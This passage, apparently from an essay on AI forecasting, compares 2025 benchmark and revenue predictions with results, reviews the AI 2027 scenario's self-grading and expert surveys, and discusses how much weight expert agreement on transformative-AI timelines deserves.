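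Later forecasters did better. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected it to advance quickly:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
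| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test results well but were much worse at predicting how the world would respond. Even those who expected rapid progress predicted only half the actual revenue. The low starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, explains part of this error.

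People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups can predict next year's scores and still disagree about how much a high score matters for real work, so we can't use accuracy on one-year forecasts to decide whose long-range forecast to trust.

The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It judged that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It judged most of the others to be on track, including a prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The median for individual predictions was 84%, but nearly half of those concerned computing power. In November 2026 the project calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario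 had predicted it would five months later. Progress could still be behind the scenario on other measures.

Surveys of experts have mostly underestimated AI progress in recent years, as Cotra's forecast did. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within 27 years, or by 2050. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude to prove one of these problems, the Riemann Hypothesis. Other mathematicians still need to check the proof. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates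 progress.

These errors don't justify moving every expert forecast to an earlier date. They mostly concern tests, where progress has been fastest, and the earlier failed predictions about robots and self-driving cars were too optimistic.

### How much agreement among experts is worth

Averaging many opinions removes errors that differ from person to person. If each of 1,580 researchers were wrong by about 20 years in a random direction, their average would be off by only about six months. But changing "task" to "occupation" in the question moved the answer by 56 years, so respondents must share most of the error, and a larger sample would not remove it. Experts also read the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people judging independently.

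The 2080s date depends on investment, politics and discoveries nobody has made. Researchers who publish at AI conferences know more than most people about how to build AI, but this gives them only a modest advantage in predicting those things.

The surveys are good evidence that transformative AI within a lifetime is a mainstream expectation among people who know the technology. Only 4% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said AGI was impossible. Even with the least favourable wording, which asked about every occupation, the forecast was an even chance by 2098, which leaves a substantial chance before the 2080s. These people could all have overlooked the same thing, but anyone who calls the idea absurd has to explain what it is.

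Experts disagree widely about the next few years, even about particular achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2025 about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of its experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The median of such a divided group describes hardly anyone's opinion. Better measurements of what AI does at work would help more than another survey.
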